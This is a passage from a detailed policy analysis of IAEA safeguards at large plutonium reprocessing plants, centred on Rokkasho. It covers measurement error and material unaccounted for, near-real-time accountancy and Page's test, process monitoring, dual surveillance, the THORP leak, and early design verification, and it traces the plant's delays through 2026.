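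Even this result took years to reach. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reports that Japan and the IAEA agreed in 1996 to take random samples of the liquid waste. In 1998 the IAEA told Japan that its results differed from the operator's declarations. The public announcement came five years later, and the official paper concedes that the correction took too long. The IAEA said throughout that it was confident nobody had diverted plutonium. Because the accounts were wrong, they could not have been the basis for that confidence. According to the official paper, the conclusion also drew on seals and cameras, inspections, and checks of the plant's design.

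At a neighboring plant that made plutonium fuel, powder stuck to the equipment inside sealed work cabinets, and by 1994 the MUF had grown to about 69 kg. The operator could measure the powder in place, but only to within about 15 percent, or 10 kg, so the IAEA could not rule out the loss of one SQ even if all the missing plutonium was in the cabinets. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the cabinets open. By Lyman's account, the operator refused until a campaign group made the matter public, and then spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment. By November 1996 the MUF was below 10 kg.

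British experience was not much more reassuring. In early 2005 an audit of Sellafield found a MUF of 29.6 kg. The Los Angeles Times' *Plant Can't Account for 66 Pounds of Plutonium* reported the official response that the figure was within international standards and that no evidence pointed to a real loss. Both may well be true, but standards based on normal measurement error allow discrepancies of several SQ at a site of that size. A few months later the operator disclosed that a pipe at THORP had leaked dissolved fuel containing about 190 kg of plutonium. This loss was larger than most thefts that critics worry about, and nobody was trying to hide it. The plant's accountants were the first to notice it, through an unusual shipper/receiver difference, but only some eight months after the leak began.

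A low MUF doesn't show that the measurements were accurate either. Accounts for Rokkasho that CNIC published in 2007, when the plant was still in testing, show a MUF of about 1.3 kg against 1,880 kg of separated plutonium. If the true error was 1 percent, the standard deviation was about 19 kg, and a result that close to zero could have occurred by chance. The accounts also began at the separation stage, so they left out the measurement of incoming fuel.

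### The dispute over large plants

Miller set out the critics' case in a paper for the Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington group. He argued that the IAEA should treat its detection goals as a real test of performance, and that large plants could not pass it. He said this might change if operators reduced the measurement error in the process area, closed the material balance every week and found better ways to measure plutonium in waste. Fifteen years later, Lyman found little progress in reducing the process-area error or measuring plutonium in waste, and doubted that frequent accounting had yet delivered what its supporters promised. He also noted that no report he had seen on Rokkasho claimed that its safeguards could meet the IAEA's goals.

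John Googin, a consultant at the Oak Ridge National Laboratory, made a more practical objection. He told the Office of Technology Assessment that enough plutonium for a weapon could be lost in a large plant's equipment for months, and that some of the plant's workers would know how to exploit this. He thought even honest operators would not always know where all their material was. Better statistics would not solve this problem, because the inspectors' accounts depend on what the operator knows.

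Greenpeace's *New Japanese plutonium plant to increase proliferation risk* (2002) brought the argument to the public, claiming that tens of kilograms a year could be stolen from Rokkasho without detection. Its *Planning for failure* (2004) repeated this more generally. The claim fits the arithmetic for an annual balance with an error of 0.2 percent or more. But it is not independent confirmation, because Greenpeace relied on the Office of Technology Assessment, whose advisory panel included Miller and Googin.

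IAEA experts replied that large plants were "safeguardable" and that accountancy was only one layer of the system. A thief would also have to get the plutonium out. At the last extraction stage, 8 kg of plutonium is dissolved in about 800 liters of solution, and after concentration it still takes up 30 to 40 liters. To remove it, a thief would need a suitable pipe or container and a route through the shielding that inspectors did not know about, and would have to get past any cameras. The experts also expected frequent accounting and continuous monitoring of the process to reduce the uncertainty itself. But they conceded that safeguards at reprocessing plants needed improvement to be technically credible.

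Lovett's position was between the two. He considered the safeguards of 1990 ineffective but thought the IAEA could meet the 8 kg goal with more frequent balances and a completely new approach. He wrote that the remaining problems were more political than technical. His evidence for the 8 kg figure was thin, because he reached it by scaling down an earlier estimate of 18 to 24 kg and admitted that the scaling was not strictly correct.

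The two sides largely agreed on the arithmetic. With a measurement error of 1 percent, one material balance a year and the usual alarm rates, the smallest detectable loss at Rokkasho is over 200 kg. They could disagree about the true size of the error, but experience at the plant can settle that, and even under the optimistic THORP figure the smallest detectable loss is almost 3 SQ.

How much the other layers add is a matter of judgment. If cameras, seals and design checks had a 90 percent chance of exposing a theft of 8 kg, independently of the accounts, an annual balance with an error of 1 percent would raise the overall chance to just under 91 percent. A balance with THORP's design precision would raise it to 93 percent. Nearly all of the assurance would come from the cameras, seals and design checks, and nobody has measured their actual chance of exposing a theft. The Office of Technology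 Assessment thought that critics who looked only at accountancy underestimated the system, but it also found it very difficult to quantify how much the other layers contributed.

It may not always be high. A large reprocessing plant has more than 1,000 openings in its shielding, including buried pipes to other buildings, and IAEA experts admitted that inspectors could never rule out hidden features. The IAEA Bulletin (1990) cautioned that automation and remote handling might make material harder for inspectors to reach. Lyman adds that the team behind Rokkasho's safeguards named open cooperation by the state and the operator as the most important factor in the safeguards' success. A government that had decided to divert plutonium would be unlikely to cooperate openly.

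The critics were right that the IAEA had not shown it could safeguard a plant of this size to the standard it applied at small ones. But the critics could not show that a theft would succeed, because they were also uncertain how well the other layers of safeguards would work. The burden of proof should still fall mainly on the IAEA, because other governments were being asked to rely on its findings.

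## Frequent accounting and continuous monitoring of the process

According to Johnson and Ehinger, the LASCAR experts recognized that the available measurements could not reliably detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium at a commercial plant in good time. They recommended near-real-time accountancy (NRTA), which means calculating material balances much more often, and process monitoring, which continuously records what happens in the tanks between balances. Inspectors used both at Rokkasho and came to rely most on process monitoring.

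### How near-real-time accountancy works

Before an annual balance, the operator can stop the plant and wash out the equipment. NRTA leaves no time for that, so the operator has to estimate how much plutonium is in the process while the solution is still flowing. Most of it is in tanks, where the operator can calculate the quantity from the level, the density and a sample. Nobody can directly measure the plutonium in the evaporators or in the equipment that separates plutonium from uranium, so the operator estimates it with a computer model. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this equipment might hold about 10 percent of the plutonium in the process. At THORP, the process area could contain nearly 600 kg of plutonium, more than 80 percent of it in tanks.

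One older plant at La Hague avoided the problem. Its operator subtracted measured output from measured input and checked that the remainder stayed within set limits. This worked because fuel passed through the plant in two days to a week, so there was never much plutonium inside. The IAEA did not accept the method for large plants. THORP and Rokkasho have big buffer tanks, and the stock in them can vary widely even when nothing is missing.

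Once the operator has an inventory, the next step is to calculate material unaccounted for (MUF) with the same formula as for a year. Suppose a plant of Rokkasho's size processes 6,400 kg of plutonium over 200 working days and closes its balance every ten days. About 320 kg enters in each period. If the errors in receipts and shipments are 0.2 percent each, they come to only 0.64 kg. The inventory matters more. THORP's designers expected an uncertainty of about 2 kg in the plutonium in process, and this error enters the balance twice, at the opening and at the close:

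σ = √(2² + 2² + 0.64² + 0.64²) ≈ 3 kg

This is much better than the 12.8 kg for an annual balance at the same plant with an overall error of 0.2 percent. But closing the balance every day would bring little further gain, because the inventory error would stay the same and keep σ at about 2.8 kg.

More balances also mean more false alarms. If each of 20 balances a year had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one that year would be 64 percent. To keep the yearly risk at 5 percent, inspectors would have to raise the alarm threshold to 2.8σ, or about 8.4 kg. A sudden loss would then have to be about 13 kg for them to have a 95 percent chance of detecting it.

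A patient thief would stay far below that threshold, so inspectors also add up the MUF values. The intermediate inventories cancel in the running total because each period's closing inventory is the next period's opening inventory. Even when nothing is stolen, the total tends to move away from zero, roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of balances. Inspectors therefore need a way to tell this random variation from a steady drift.

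### Page's test

The British statistician E. S. Page published a simple method in 1954 for detecting a small, lasting change in a series of measurements. Applied to plutonium accounts, Page's test keeps a score S that starts at zero. After each balance, the inspector updates it:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + MUFᵢ − k)

The inspector investigates when the score S exceeds a limit h. The allowance k makes S shrink when nothing is missing, and the zero floor prevents old surpluses from hiding a new loss. A small k is better for detecting slow thefts, and a larger k is better for sudden ones.

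In the invented series below, σ is 3 kg, k is 1.5 kg and h is 12 kg. With these settings, the chance of a false alarm over 20 balances is about 5 percent. Nothing is missing in the first four periods, but starting in the fifth, somebody takes 3 kg every ten days.

| Balance | Plutonium taken (kg) | MUF (kg) | Running total of MUF (kg) | Score S (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
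| 2 | 0 | −4 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 3 | −1 | 5 | 2 |
| 7 | 3 | 8 | 13 | 8.5 |
| 8 | 3 | 2 | 15 | 9 |
| 9 | 3 | −2 | 13 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 3 | 6 | 19 | 10 |
| 11 | 3 | 1 | 20 | 9.5 |
| 12 | 3 | 5 | 25 | 13 |

At the fifth balance, for example, the score is 0 + 6 − 1.5 = 4.5 kg. At the sixth it is 4.5 − 1 − 1.5 = 2 kg. No single MUF reaches the 8.4 kg threshold, but the score passes 12 kg at the twelfth balance and sets off the alarm. By then the thief has 24 kg, or 3 significant quantities (SQ), having passed 8 kg at the seventh balance, fifty days earlier. This series is fairly typical, since with these settings a steady loss of one σ per balance takes on average a little over eight balances to detect.

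The example treats the errors in successive balances as independent, but in practice they are linked. If the operator overestimates the stock on day ten, the balance that ends that day shows too much plutonium and the next shows too little. Analysts usually transform the MUF values to remove this link before applying the test.

Published estimates of what NRTA could detect are in the same range as these results. The Office of Technology Assessment cites a 1985 study from the Karlsruhe research center that put the limit at about 17 kg for an abrupt loss and 24 kg for a protracted one. A 1984 comparison of statistical tests found that NRTA might lower detection thresholds up to tenfold, which still left uncertainties of 15 to 30 kg. Some experts speculated that NRTA could detect an abrupt loss of 8 kg even at an 800-tonne plant. All these figures predate any use of NRTA at such a plant.

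The IAEA's 1982 report on TASTEX, the joint exercise at Tokai, argued more hopefully that no check has to be both fast and precise. A sudden theft must be caught quickly, but it is large enough for a rough check to detect. Detecting a slow theft takes precision, but there is time to achieve it. The reasoning is sound, but a large plant may not be able to achieve enough precision. If a thief spreads 8 kg over 20 balances, the loss in each is only 0.4 kg, about one seventh of σ in the example. This is well below the allowance k, so the score would keep falling back to zero.

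### Why the test needs a loss-free period

Bias is a further problem, because Page's test cannot distinguish it from steady theft. If the measurement of incoming plutonium is consistently 0.3 percent too high, the accounts of a plant that receives 320 kg every ten days will show a shortage of about 1 kg each time, as they would if a thief took that amount.

To correct for bias, inspectors need a series of MUF values from a period when they are confident that nobody is taking plutonium. The average of these values includes the normal bias and the small amounts of plutonium that regularly stick in pipes and tanks, and inspectors can subtract it from later results. At a new plant, they start collecting this baseline during commissioning, when the operator tests the equipment before full production.

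An operator who planned a theft could spoil the baseline by adding and removing material at random during those months. The plant's normal errors would then look larger than they are, and a later loss would be easier to hide. The IAEA intended to check for this by comparing the results with its target values for measurements and with results from similar plants. But very few similar plants existed, and most had unique designs. The Office of Technology Assessment expected NRTA's performance at large plants to stay uncertain for some time.

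Experience at Tokai was also mixed. Ehinger and Johnson write that NRTA, adopted in 1991, gave inspectors a more timely view of the monthly MUF, but that the software was hard to use and the results needed regular interpretation. The operator also lacked reliable figures for its own measurement errors, which are needed to set k and h sensibly.

### Taking stock every ten days

The IAEA had applied NRTA every 30 days at plants in Japan, Belgium and Germany, which fitted its goal of detecting a plutonium loss within a month. For Rokkasho, it concluded that a 30-day balance would probably not reveal the loss of one SQ. *Advanced Safeguards Approaches for New Reprocessing Facilities* (Durst, Therios and colleagues, 2007) explains that the agency therefore shortened the interval to between seven and ten days and added automated monitoring of the solutions.

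Johnson and Ehinger give a more practical reason for frequent accounting. Rokkasho's automatic sampling system sends small vials through pneumatic tubes to the laboratories. Each of its 23 sampling benches can serve up to 24 vessels, but the system can sample only a few vessels at the same time. At a monthly stocktaking, inspectors could not get enough random samples to verify the whole inventory at once, so they took fewer samples at a time and repeated the exercise about three times a month.

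Simultaneous sampling matters because the plutonium keeps moving. If an inspector samples one tank at noon and another at three o'clock, they may count the same solution twice or miss it entirely. The operator and inspectors reduce this problem by choosing a cutoff time when most of the plutonium is in tanks they can measure. Random sampling at short notice is valuable because a dishonest operator cannot prepare for it, but it is difficult because the pneumatic system must be scheduled well in advance.

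The plutonium outside the tanks was harder to account for. Rokkasho separates plutonium in pulsed columns, tall vessels in which pulses of pressure mix the solution with a solvent. JNFL, the plant's operator, built scale models of a column and of the plutonium evaporator to work out how much each holds under different conditions. Johnson and Ehinger praise this work but add that plutonium left in the piping is harder to determine. They recommend compact plants with as little piping as possible.

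A constant error in these estimates does little harm because it affects the opening and closing inventories equally and cancels out. But if the columns and evaporators hold 60 kg, a 5 percent change that the model misses would add 3 kg to the MUF, which equals σ in the earlier example. Cutoff times therefore work best when the plant is in a similar state at each one.

### Continuous monitoring at Rokkasho

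Johnson and Ehinger call process monitoring the "center piece" of the safeguards approach at Rokkasho. Inspectors there use more than 50 measurement and monitoring systems, most of which follow plutonium from the spent fuel store to the finished powder. The inspectors want to know whether the plant is running as the operator has declared. If it is, they have more reason to trust the inventories and transfers in the accounts.

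In the liquid part of the plant, instruments record the level and density of solution in 92 vessels. Inspectors have their own high-accuracy pressure gauges on the 12 most important vessels, and during commissioning they used these gauges to measure volume to within 0.05 percent. For the other 80, inspectors receive a copy of the signal from the operator's sensors.

Software then looks for events, such as a transfer from one tank to another, and compares each with a reference pattern. It also compares the volume that leaves one tank with the volume that arrives in the next. If 1,000 liters leave and only 950 arrive, inspectors can ask about a specific time and place, which they couldn't do if all they had was a MUF of 5 kg at the end of a ten-day period.

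Continuous monitoring is far more sensitive than accounting to some thefts. In a 20,000-liter tank, a measurement error of 0.05 percent is 10 liters. Soon after dissolution, a liter contains about 2 grams of plutonium, so 10 liters contain only about 20 grams. A thief who stayed within that error each time would need about 400 thefts to collect 8 kg.

But a gauge of this kind measures volume and density, not plutonium concentration. A thief could remove solution and replace it with the same amount of liquid containing less plutonium. If the replacement had a similar density, neither the level nor the density reading would reveal the theft. Inspectors would need to analyze a sample to detect it, but samples are scarce and analysis is slow. Durst and colleagues report that timely results remained difficult to obtain even with a laboratory at the plant.

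Durst and colleagues therefore wanted an instrument that could measure plutonium, uranium and similar elements in flowing solutions to within 1 percent. They considered remote monitoring of a reprocessing plant impossible without one. A 1 percent error would be too large for the main accounts, but the instrument could still detect that a thief had replaced most of the plutonium in a tank with acid.

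This gap is smaller in the powder part of the plant. Rokkasho mixes its plutonium with uranium and converts the mixture to an oxide powder, known as MOX, inside sealed work cabinets. The cabinets have 142 detectors that count neutrons from the powder. A computer converts the counts into quantities of plutonium, using the composition of the solution that went in. The IAEA and the operator calibrated the system by putting known amounts of plutonium into the cabinets. The detectors also show how much powder remains after cleaning, which would have been useful at the Tokai fuel plant, where 69 kg built up out of sight.

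To estimate the plutonium in waste, inspectors count neutrons from curium, another element in spent fuel, and apply the expected ratio of plutonium to curium. Durst and colleagues question this method because the ratio may not stay constant throughout the process. Inspectors also track neptunium, which, like plutonium, can be used in a weapon. The operator declares where the neptunium should go, and finding it elsewhere would suggest that the plant is not running as declared.

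These systems and about 70 cameras produced around 2 gigabytes of data a day. In 2007 Durst and colleagues wrote that the automatic analysis of tank data was not fully working, so inspectors still had to evaluate much of it by hand. Two years later Ehinger and Johnson described the software as highly developed and in routine use, so the work may have been finished by then. They still thought the plant had too many cameras, because reviewing the images took so much of the inspectors' time.

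Process monitoring made theft at Rokkasho harder, but its contribution is as difficult to quantify as that of seals and cameras, because it depends on the thief's route and knowledge of the instruments. Centering the system on process monitoring therefore answered one of the critics' objections, that accounting was too weak, but did not give them a number they could check.

### Two independent systems for the stores

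Once the plutonium is in sealed canisters, inspectors can return to counting items. Remeasuring every canister would take a lot of work and bring people close to radioactive material. LASCAR instead recommended dual containment and surveillance (C/S), in which inspectors install two separate systems of seals, cameras or other sensors, so that if one fails, the other still shows whether anyone has moved anything.

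At Rokkasho, inspectors first weigh each MOX canister and measure it with neutron and gamma-ray detectors. Neutron counters and eight cameras then track it to the store. Two systems monitor the inside of the store. One consists of two cameras that overlook the storage pits. The other has neutron detectors at the entrance hatch, the unloading position and the personnel door, a metal seal on the back door, and a camera that reads each canister's number. If a fault disabled every camera, the neutron detectors and the seal would still work.

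The uranium store has a simpler arrangement. Four cameras watch the route into the storage bays. When a bay is full, inspectors block the rail that the transfer machine runs on and seal the block.

Dual C/S can greatly reduce the need to remeasure canisters, but it only preserves what inspectors already know. If the first measurement of a canister was wrong, the error will remain even if both surveillance systems work perfectly. The method also cannot replace measurement in the process area, where the plutonium moves constantly and changes form.

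### The THORP leak

The leak at THORP, one of the plants LASCAR studied, is a rare test of how quickly the staff of a large modern plant notice missing plutonium. On 20 April 2005, a remote camera showed a pool of dissolved fuel on the floor of a shielded cell. Engineering X's *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector* puts the leak at 83,000 liters, containing 22 tonnes of uranium and 160 kg of plutonium. An earlier estimate put the plutonium at 190 kg, but 160 kg is still 20 SQ. The liquid would have filled its intended tank three and a half times.

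A pipe connection to the accountancy tank had broken, most likely from metal fatigue, according to *Culture clubbed*, Nuclear Engineering International's summary of the British nuclear regulator's investigation. The tank hung from supports and swayed when the operator stirred its contents. Late design changes had allowed this movement, and the operator changed its practices around 1997 without properly considering the strain on the pipes.

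The leak went unnoticed for eight months and was apparently small at first. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005) dates the main break to about 15 January 2005, based on records of the cell's temperature and the liquid level in its sump, a low point that collects spills. If nearly all the liquid escaped between then and 20 April, the plant lost an average of 1.7 kg of plutonium a day, or one SQ every five days. According to Human Factors 101's *THORP (Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant)*, the plant's safety case had assumed that staff would find and recover such a leak within a few days.

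World Nuclear News' *Thorp report calls for sustained excellence* notes discrepancies in the accounts. These, along with signs of liquid in the sump, eventually led staff to send in the camera. More frequent balances in the chemical process area would probably not have helped, because the solution escaped before it reached the accountancy tank. A balance that starts with the measurement at that tank would never have included the lost material, so its MUF could have stayed close to zero however often the accountants calculated it. The accountants could see the loss only in the shipper/receiver difference.

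Process monitoring was better suited to the problem. Comparing the volume sent toward the tank with the volume that arrived, as the software at Rokkasho does, should have shown a loss of this size within days. Even without that comparison, THORP had warning signs. Instruments in the cell recorded the rising liquid, and investigators later used those records to date the break. The regulator also criticized the state of the leak detection equipment. Nuclear Engineering International's article on the operator's own inquiry describes missed samples and abnormal results that nobody questioned. More than a month passed between the first clear signals and the shutdown. The inquiry blamed a "new plant" culture, in which staff did not expect THORP to leak.

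Rokkasho has some protection against this kind of complacency, because inspectors as well as the operator receive much of the data, and software flags discrepancies for them. It is also the inspectors' job to be suspicious, while THORP's staff were trying to keep a plant running. Still, a thief, unlike anyone at THORP, would try to hide the loss and replace the missing solution with something else, and would choose a route without a sump gauge.

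## Giving inspectors the plant design before construction

Inspectors need to know where the pipes run to judge where a thief could draw off plutonium. In a working reprocessing plant, most of the pipes are behind shielding, so inspectors should learn the layout before the plant starts. LASCAR's first recommendation was that the state and the operator send the IAEA the design early. The IAEA could then tell the builders what equipment inspectors needed, and estimate its own staff and costs, before construction began.

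### What a state submits

A state describes a new plant by answering the design information questionnaire. Ehinger and Johnson draw on the problems at Tokai to set out what the answers should contain. Inspectors need accurate drawings of the shielded cells, equipment and flow routes wherever the operator measures plutonium. They also need the procedures for sampling, stirring and transferring solutions, and the expected error of every measurement used in the accounts. The operator should declare in advance how much liquid waste it expects to produce and how much plutonium it expects to remain in the hulls, so that inspectors notice if the plant exceeds those amounts.

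Operators often treat details of the chemical process as proprietary, and Ehinger and Johnson write that these details remain difficult to get. The most sensitive drawings can stay at the plant in a controlled area under both IAEA and state seals. Inspectors can also check some features indirectly, by watching tests or examining the surrounding equipment.

IAEA inspectors first check whether the documents are complete enough for planning safeguards. They then visit the site to compare the plant with the drawings, a step called design information verification. They repeat these visits for as long as the plant exists, because an operator can add a pipe after the first one.

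### The Board's decision of 1992

Under the old rule, a state could wait until six months before a plant opened to send the IAEA its design. In February 1992, the IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of about three dozen member states, called on states to send preliminary information as soon as they decide to build a plant, and to add to it as the design develops. The standard safeguards agreement leaves the deadline to a supplementary document between the IAEA and each state, so the Board could tighten the rule without reopening the agreements. Each state still had to accept the new wording.

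LASCAR recommended much the same change, but the Board acted three months before the forum's last plenary, so it was not responding to the final report. The Board had a more urgent reason to act because inspectors had uncovered a secret nuclear weapons program in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, and the old rule allowed a state to build an entire plant before telling anyone about it.

Ehinger and Johnson discuss both the six-month rule and the forum, but neither of their accounts of Rokkasho mentions the Board's decision. The forum may still have had some influence on it, since the forum's five governments normally have seats on the Board and their experts had been meeting for more than three years by 1992. But this is only an inference from overlapping membership, and Iraq alone is enough to explain the decision.

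The new rule probably made little difference at Rokkasho. According to Johnson and Ehinger, the IAEA received the plant's preliminary design very early, which let inspectors visit the site and plan their work. Rokkasho is a good test of how much early design information helps, because the state and the operator did what the forum advised.

### The Rokkasho timeline

Construction began in 1993, a year after LASCAR reported. Suzuki (2023), in *Rokkasho redux*, gives 1997 as the first target for completion.

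| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1987 | The IAEA starts planning for Rokkasho |
| 1988 | Safeguards talks begin, and LASCAR first meets |
| 1991 | The IAEA opens its project office |
| May 1992 | LASCAR delivers its report |
| 1993 | Construction starts |
| 1997 | Original target for completion |
| March 2006 | Safeguards formally begin |
| 2006–2008 | Tests with spent fuel reveal technical problems |
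| June 2008 | The IAEA approves an "integrated" approach, which combines inspections at the plant with its knowledge of Japan's whole nuclear program |
| August 2024 | JNFL, the operator, postpones completion for the 27th time |

The IAEA's project office had five heads between 1991 and 2006. By the end, its team had about 35 members from across the agency, along with experts on loan from five governments. Ehinger and Johnson list the loss of experienced people as a lasting problem for the IAEA. A designer who asked in 1992 why inspectors wanted a particular camera would probably have been dealing with someone else by the time it arrived.

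In July 2024 the main construction work was about 99 percent finished and the tests with spent fuel about 96 percent, according to Aomori Prefecture, where the plant stands. A month later JNFL moved completion from that year to fiscal 2026, which ends in March 2027. The reported problems were unrelated to safeguards. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant delayed until at least 2027* (2024) says one major cause was a long review of the ground model JNFL needed for the plant's earthquake-resistant design. Japan's safety regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, was also concerned that the project was "schedule-driven".

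The new date looks doubtful too. In May 2026 the governor of Aomori said that completion "will definitely be delayed" again, while the national government insisted that the deadline stood, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026). On 7 September, less than seven months before the deadline, JNFL was still preparing an amended application for approval of its detailed design, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's record of that day's meeting, *第592回核燃料施設等の新規制基準適合性に係る審査会合 日本原燃株式会社 設工認申請の対応状況に係る審議結果* (2026). The regulator also asked the company to work out how it will carry out its final inspections.

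The plant would not start separating plutonium as soon as it was completed. JNFL counts the plant as complete when the regulator confirms those inspections, and as operating only when it begins to cut up new spent fuel, according to a questionnaire by the campaign group FoE Japan, *六ヶ所再処理工場のしゅん工前のガラス固化体製造（溶液・廃液処理）に関する質問書* (2026). JNFL wants to start treating the tests' leftover liquid waste before the plant is complete, but the regulator's chairman has said that this is unnecessary.

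Under JNFL's January 2026 plan, the plant would reprocess its first 70 tonnes of fuel between October 2027 and March 2028. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026) puts the plutonium from that fuel at 0.6 tonnes. In fiscal 2030, the plant would reprocess 400 tonnes of fuel and produce 3.2 tonnes of plutonium. The IAEA designed its safeguards for 800 tonnes of fuel a year, so they will not operate at their intended workload this decade.

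The delays also make inspectors' knowledge of the building less current. Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited is still adding protection against tornadoes, fires, internal flooding and severe accidents. The schedule in its *再処理工場のしゅん工に向けた進捗状況（2026年7月28日時点）* (2026) includes connecting new equipment to old and cutting off the pipe that discharges water into the sea. Inspectors verified most of the plant before 2006, and every such change makes part of that work out of date. The forum was right to ask for verification throughout a plant's life, though its members probably did not expect such a long delay before the plant opened.

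### Deciding what to check

Rokkasho was too big for the IAEA to verify every feature that mattered to safeguards. Inspectors ranked the features by importance, checked every feature in the top group, and randomly sampled the rest, at rates that fell to a low level for the least important.

The IAEA went through the plant design to find the tanks where an error or a false reading could hide plutonium. It chose slightly under 100 of the hundreds of vessels that the operator's control system monitors. Inspectors then took part in calibrating them. Technicians set up a container of known volume, called a prover, often inside the cell. They added measured amounts of liquid from it to the tank and recorded the pressure after each addition. One complete series of additions is called a calibration pass.

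For the least important of these vessels, inspectors watched no passes and used the operator's data to derive their own equations for converting pressure to volume. This would expose a mistake in the operator's arithmetic but not a false reading. For more important vessels, they watched at least one pass and recorded the data themselves. For the most important vessels, they fully inspected three passes.

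Repeating a calibration does not reveal a bias. If the prover held 0.1 percent more than its labeled volume, all three passes would be wrong by the same amount. Inspectors therefore had good reason to be in the room and check the equipment, even though Johnson and Ehinger describe the work as slow and demanding. They also point out that later calibrations are harder, because once a cell is closed, technicians have to add the liquid through pipes from outside, often by a different route from the original one. Building in a permanent calibration system from the start would have let technicians repeat the first procedure exactly.

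The main concern with pipes and other equipment inside the cells was that somebody might change them after the inspectors left. Inspectors traced and documented the critical pipe runs, then rechecked a random selection of each cell's features just before workers permanently closed it. Random checks are much better at exposing a scheme that requires many alterations than one that requires few. If inspectors recheck one feature in ten, they have only a 10 percent chance of finding a single added pipe, but a 65 percent chance of finding at least one of ten separate alterations.

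Ehinger and Johnson acknowledge that the effort to preserve continuity of knowledge did not always succeed. Inspectors could in theory get back to some of the critical pipes, but only with great difficulty.

At the project office's request, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in Ispra, Italy, developed a laser scanner that measures distances across a room and builds a three-dimensional digital record of its pipes and structures. Inspectors can scan the room again later and look for differences between the two records. They can also use the scanner to measure the pipes and compare their dimensions with the drawings. Inspectors had a precise record of the cells as built, but in 2010 the scanner still needed modification before anybody could take it back into contaminated areas, where a hidden change would matter most.

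### The input tank

JNFL worked hardest to get the input accountability tank right before construction. The Japanese built an exact copy at a demonstration facility to study how it worked and how well they could measure its contents.

The real tank still had a serious fault. Dip tubes carry the air used to measure the liquid's level, and the tank's designers had put sheaths around them to keep them steady during stirring. The method works only if the air leaves each tube freely at a known depth. During cold commissioning, when the operator tests a plant without spent fuel, staff found that air was collecting under the sheaths and distorting the pressure readings. The IAEA asked for a change, and the operator had to cut the sheaths away. Ehinger and Johnson say only that this took a lot of time and money.

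Even a small distortion would have mattered. Suppose the liquid in a straight-sided tank is 4 meters deep and trapped air shifts the reading by the equivalent of 1 centimeter. The measured volume is wrong by 0.25 percent. If the error is the same for every batch, it adds up to 16 kg a year, or two significant quantities, at a plant that handles 6,400 kg of plutonium a year.

Neither account explains why tests on an exact copy missed the problem. The staff may have tested the copy under different conditions or been looking for something else. Johnson and Ehinger still strongly recommend building such copies, and they want the IAEA and state authorities to take an active part in verifying the results. Inspectors who depend on a pressure reading might have examined the sheaths more closely than engineers who wanted the tubes to stay still.

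Testing found the fault before any spent fuel had passed through the tank, so workers could still get at it to make the repair. After a year or two of operation, radiation would have made the same repair far harder, and inspectors might have had to accept a correction factor instead.

### Why the early design changed so little

The input tank was an exception, because the IAEA asked for a change to the plant and got it. Johnson and Ehinger write that early design information should have allowed the two sides to discuss many such changes while they were still possible. At Rokkasho this mostly did not happen, because JNFL's contracts made design changes very difficult and the IAEA could not yet say in detail what it needed, or even what its overall approach to the plant would be.

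Either problem alone would have blocked most changes. A contractor will want a drawing and a price before moving a pipe or enlarging a sampling bench, and the IAEA had neither a drawing nor a settled list of requests. Even with a list, JNFL would have had to renegotiate with its builders to make the changes. Johnson and Ehinger call the IAEA's part in this somewhat to be expected. They have a point, since the agency needed to study the design before it could react.

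The forum was supposed to help with this, but it finished too late and its advice was too general. It reported about a year before construction started, when the project office was only about a year old. Its recommendations named kinds of equipment, such as process monitoring and an on-site laboratory. From them, JNFL could learn to expect an inspectors' laboratory, but a builder also needs to know how many sampling lines to run to it and how many tanks inspectors will want to sample at once.

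The sampling system shows the effects of the delay. Inspectors adopted their ten-day routine partly because of the system's limits, in effect fitting their method to the plant. The agency also started too late on the software for its own data, which forced the operator to make costly changes.

By 2009, Ehinger and Johnson could write the list that the IAEA had lacked. For future plants, they recommend permanent calibration systems, cameras with a view into important cells, better sampling, and accountancy tanks designed for measurement. They also want operators to recycle less solution within the process and keep waste handling clearly separate. Much of this is ordinary engineering, and some of the needs were familiar from Tokai, so the IAEA could probably have asked for part of it in 1991. The rest came from experience at Rokkasho itself, so early consultation could not have supplied it.

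The operator's side describes the process more favorably. *Safeguards Lessons Learned from the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant*, written by Orano and JNFL engineers, says that JNFL studied how to build inspection requirements into the process design, partly to reduce installation and maintenance costs. The paper presents this as an early case of what specialists now call "safeguards by design". The main result it describes is that inspectors receive a copy of the signal from the operator's own instruments. The two accounts are compatible, because a company can split an instrument's signal cable without changing the layout of the plant's tanks.

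The parties cooperated well enough to agree on a system in the end, though their goodwill did not make the contracts any easier to change. Johnson, Iwamoto and colleagues (2016) write in *Collaboration Between the IAEA, Japan State Authorities, and JNFL* that the project could not have reached agreement without close collaboration among the three parties. They include people from the IAEA, JNFL and Japan's safeguards organization, so a generous verdict is to be expected. But nothing in the inspectors' own accounts suggests that JNFL or the Japanese government was obstructive.

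### UP3 and the J-MOX fuel plant

France's UP3 plant has the same capacity, 800 tonnes a year. A 1992 conference paper from the plant's operator, COGEMA, and the French firm NUSYS, *Safeguards for radioactive wastes from spent fuel reprocessing at UP3*, reports that considering safeguards early had "proven helpful" and had shown where inspections could be simpler without becoming less effective. The plant has four material balance areas, which the paper says make it easier to fit safeguards around the plant's operations.

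This is weak evidence that early design works, because it is the operator's own judgment and the benefit the operator describes is mainly saved effort. UP3 was also an easier test than Rokkasho, because the IAEA took part in safeguards only at the fuel unloading and storage facilities. Euratom alone covered the rest, including the part that separates plutonium.

A better test is under way at J-MOX, a factory next to Rokkasho that will turn the plant's MOX powder into reactor fuel, up to 130 tonnes a year. The IAEA and the same operator and government are designing its safeguards with Rokkasho in mind. Chew, Emmer and colleagues describe the work from all three points of view in *J-MOX Project*.

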